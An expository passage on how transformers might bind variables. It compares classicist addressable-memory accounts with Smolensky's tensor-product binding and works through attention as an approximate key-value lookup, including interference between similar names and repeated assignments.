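How much reassignment should count depends on one's theory of variables. Classicists base theirs on the conventional computer. Gallistel and King, in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), argue that a brain needs a memory it can write to and read from, with addresses that let any later computation find a stored value. Marcus adds that operations must treat all values alike. On this view, the nine heads in LLaMA-13B are at best part of the reading mechanism. A classicist would also want to know what serves as the address of x and how the model replaces an outdated value.

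Connectionists have their own account of binding, which needs no separate memory cells. In the tensor products that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, a vector for a role, such as a variable, combines with a vector for its filler, such as a number. If **x** and **y** are vectors for the names and **n** stands for the vector of a number, the two assignments in the usual prompt become a single matrix:

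$$T = \mathbf{n}_{52}\,\mathbf{x}^{\top} + \mathbf{n}_{21}\,\mathbf{y}^{\top}$$

Multiplying this matrix by **x** looks up the value. If the name vectors have length 1, the result is

$$T\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{n}_{52} + (\mathbf{y}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{n}_{21}$$

If the vectors for x and y are at right angles, the last term is zero and the lookup returns exactly 52. If their overlap is 0.1, a tenth of the vector for 21 is added to the result. The system therefore has variables in the sense that any name can be paired with any number, although similar names interfere. This is a counterexample to the claim that neural networks can only store associations between particular inputs and outputs.

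Dhayalkar interprets attention as an approximate version of such a lookup. Each earlier token has a key, which serves as the role, and a content vector, which serves as the filler. A head compares its query with the keys and returns a weighted mixture of the contents. If the key for x scores 4 points higher than the key for y, and no other token matters, the head returns about 98% of the content for 52 and 2% of the content for 21. The approximation works best when the keys are nearly at right angles and attention is concentrated on a few tokens. The paper is a conceptual synthesis, so it can't show that LLaMA-13B works this way, but it explains how a transformer could bind variables without a conventional memory and why it might sometimes confuse them.

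In one respect, a transformer is closer to the classicist's memory than Smolensky's matrix is. It keeps each pair at its own token position, where attention can find it by its key, instead of adding all the pairs together. But it can't overwrite anything, because later tokens can't change the activations at earlier ones. After "x=52, x=34", both pairs remain available under the same name. If their keys matched the query equally well, an attention head would return an even blend of 52 and 34, so the model also needs a record of which assignment came last.
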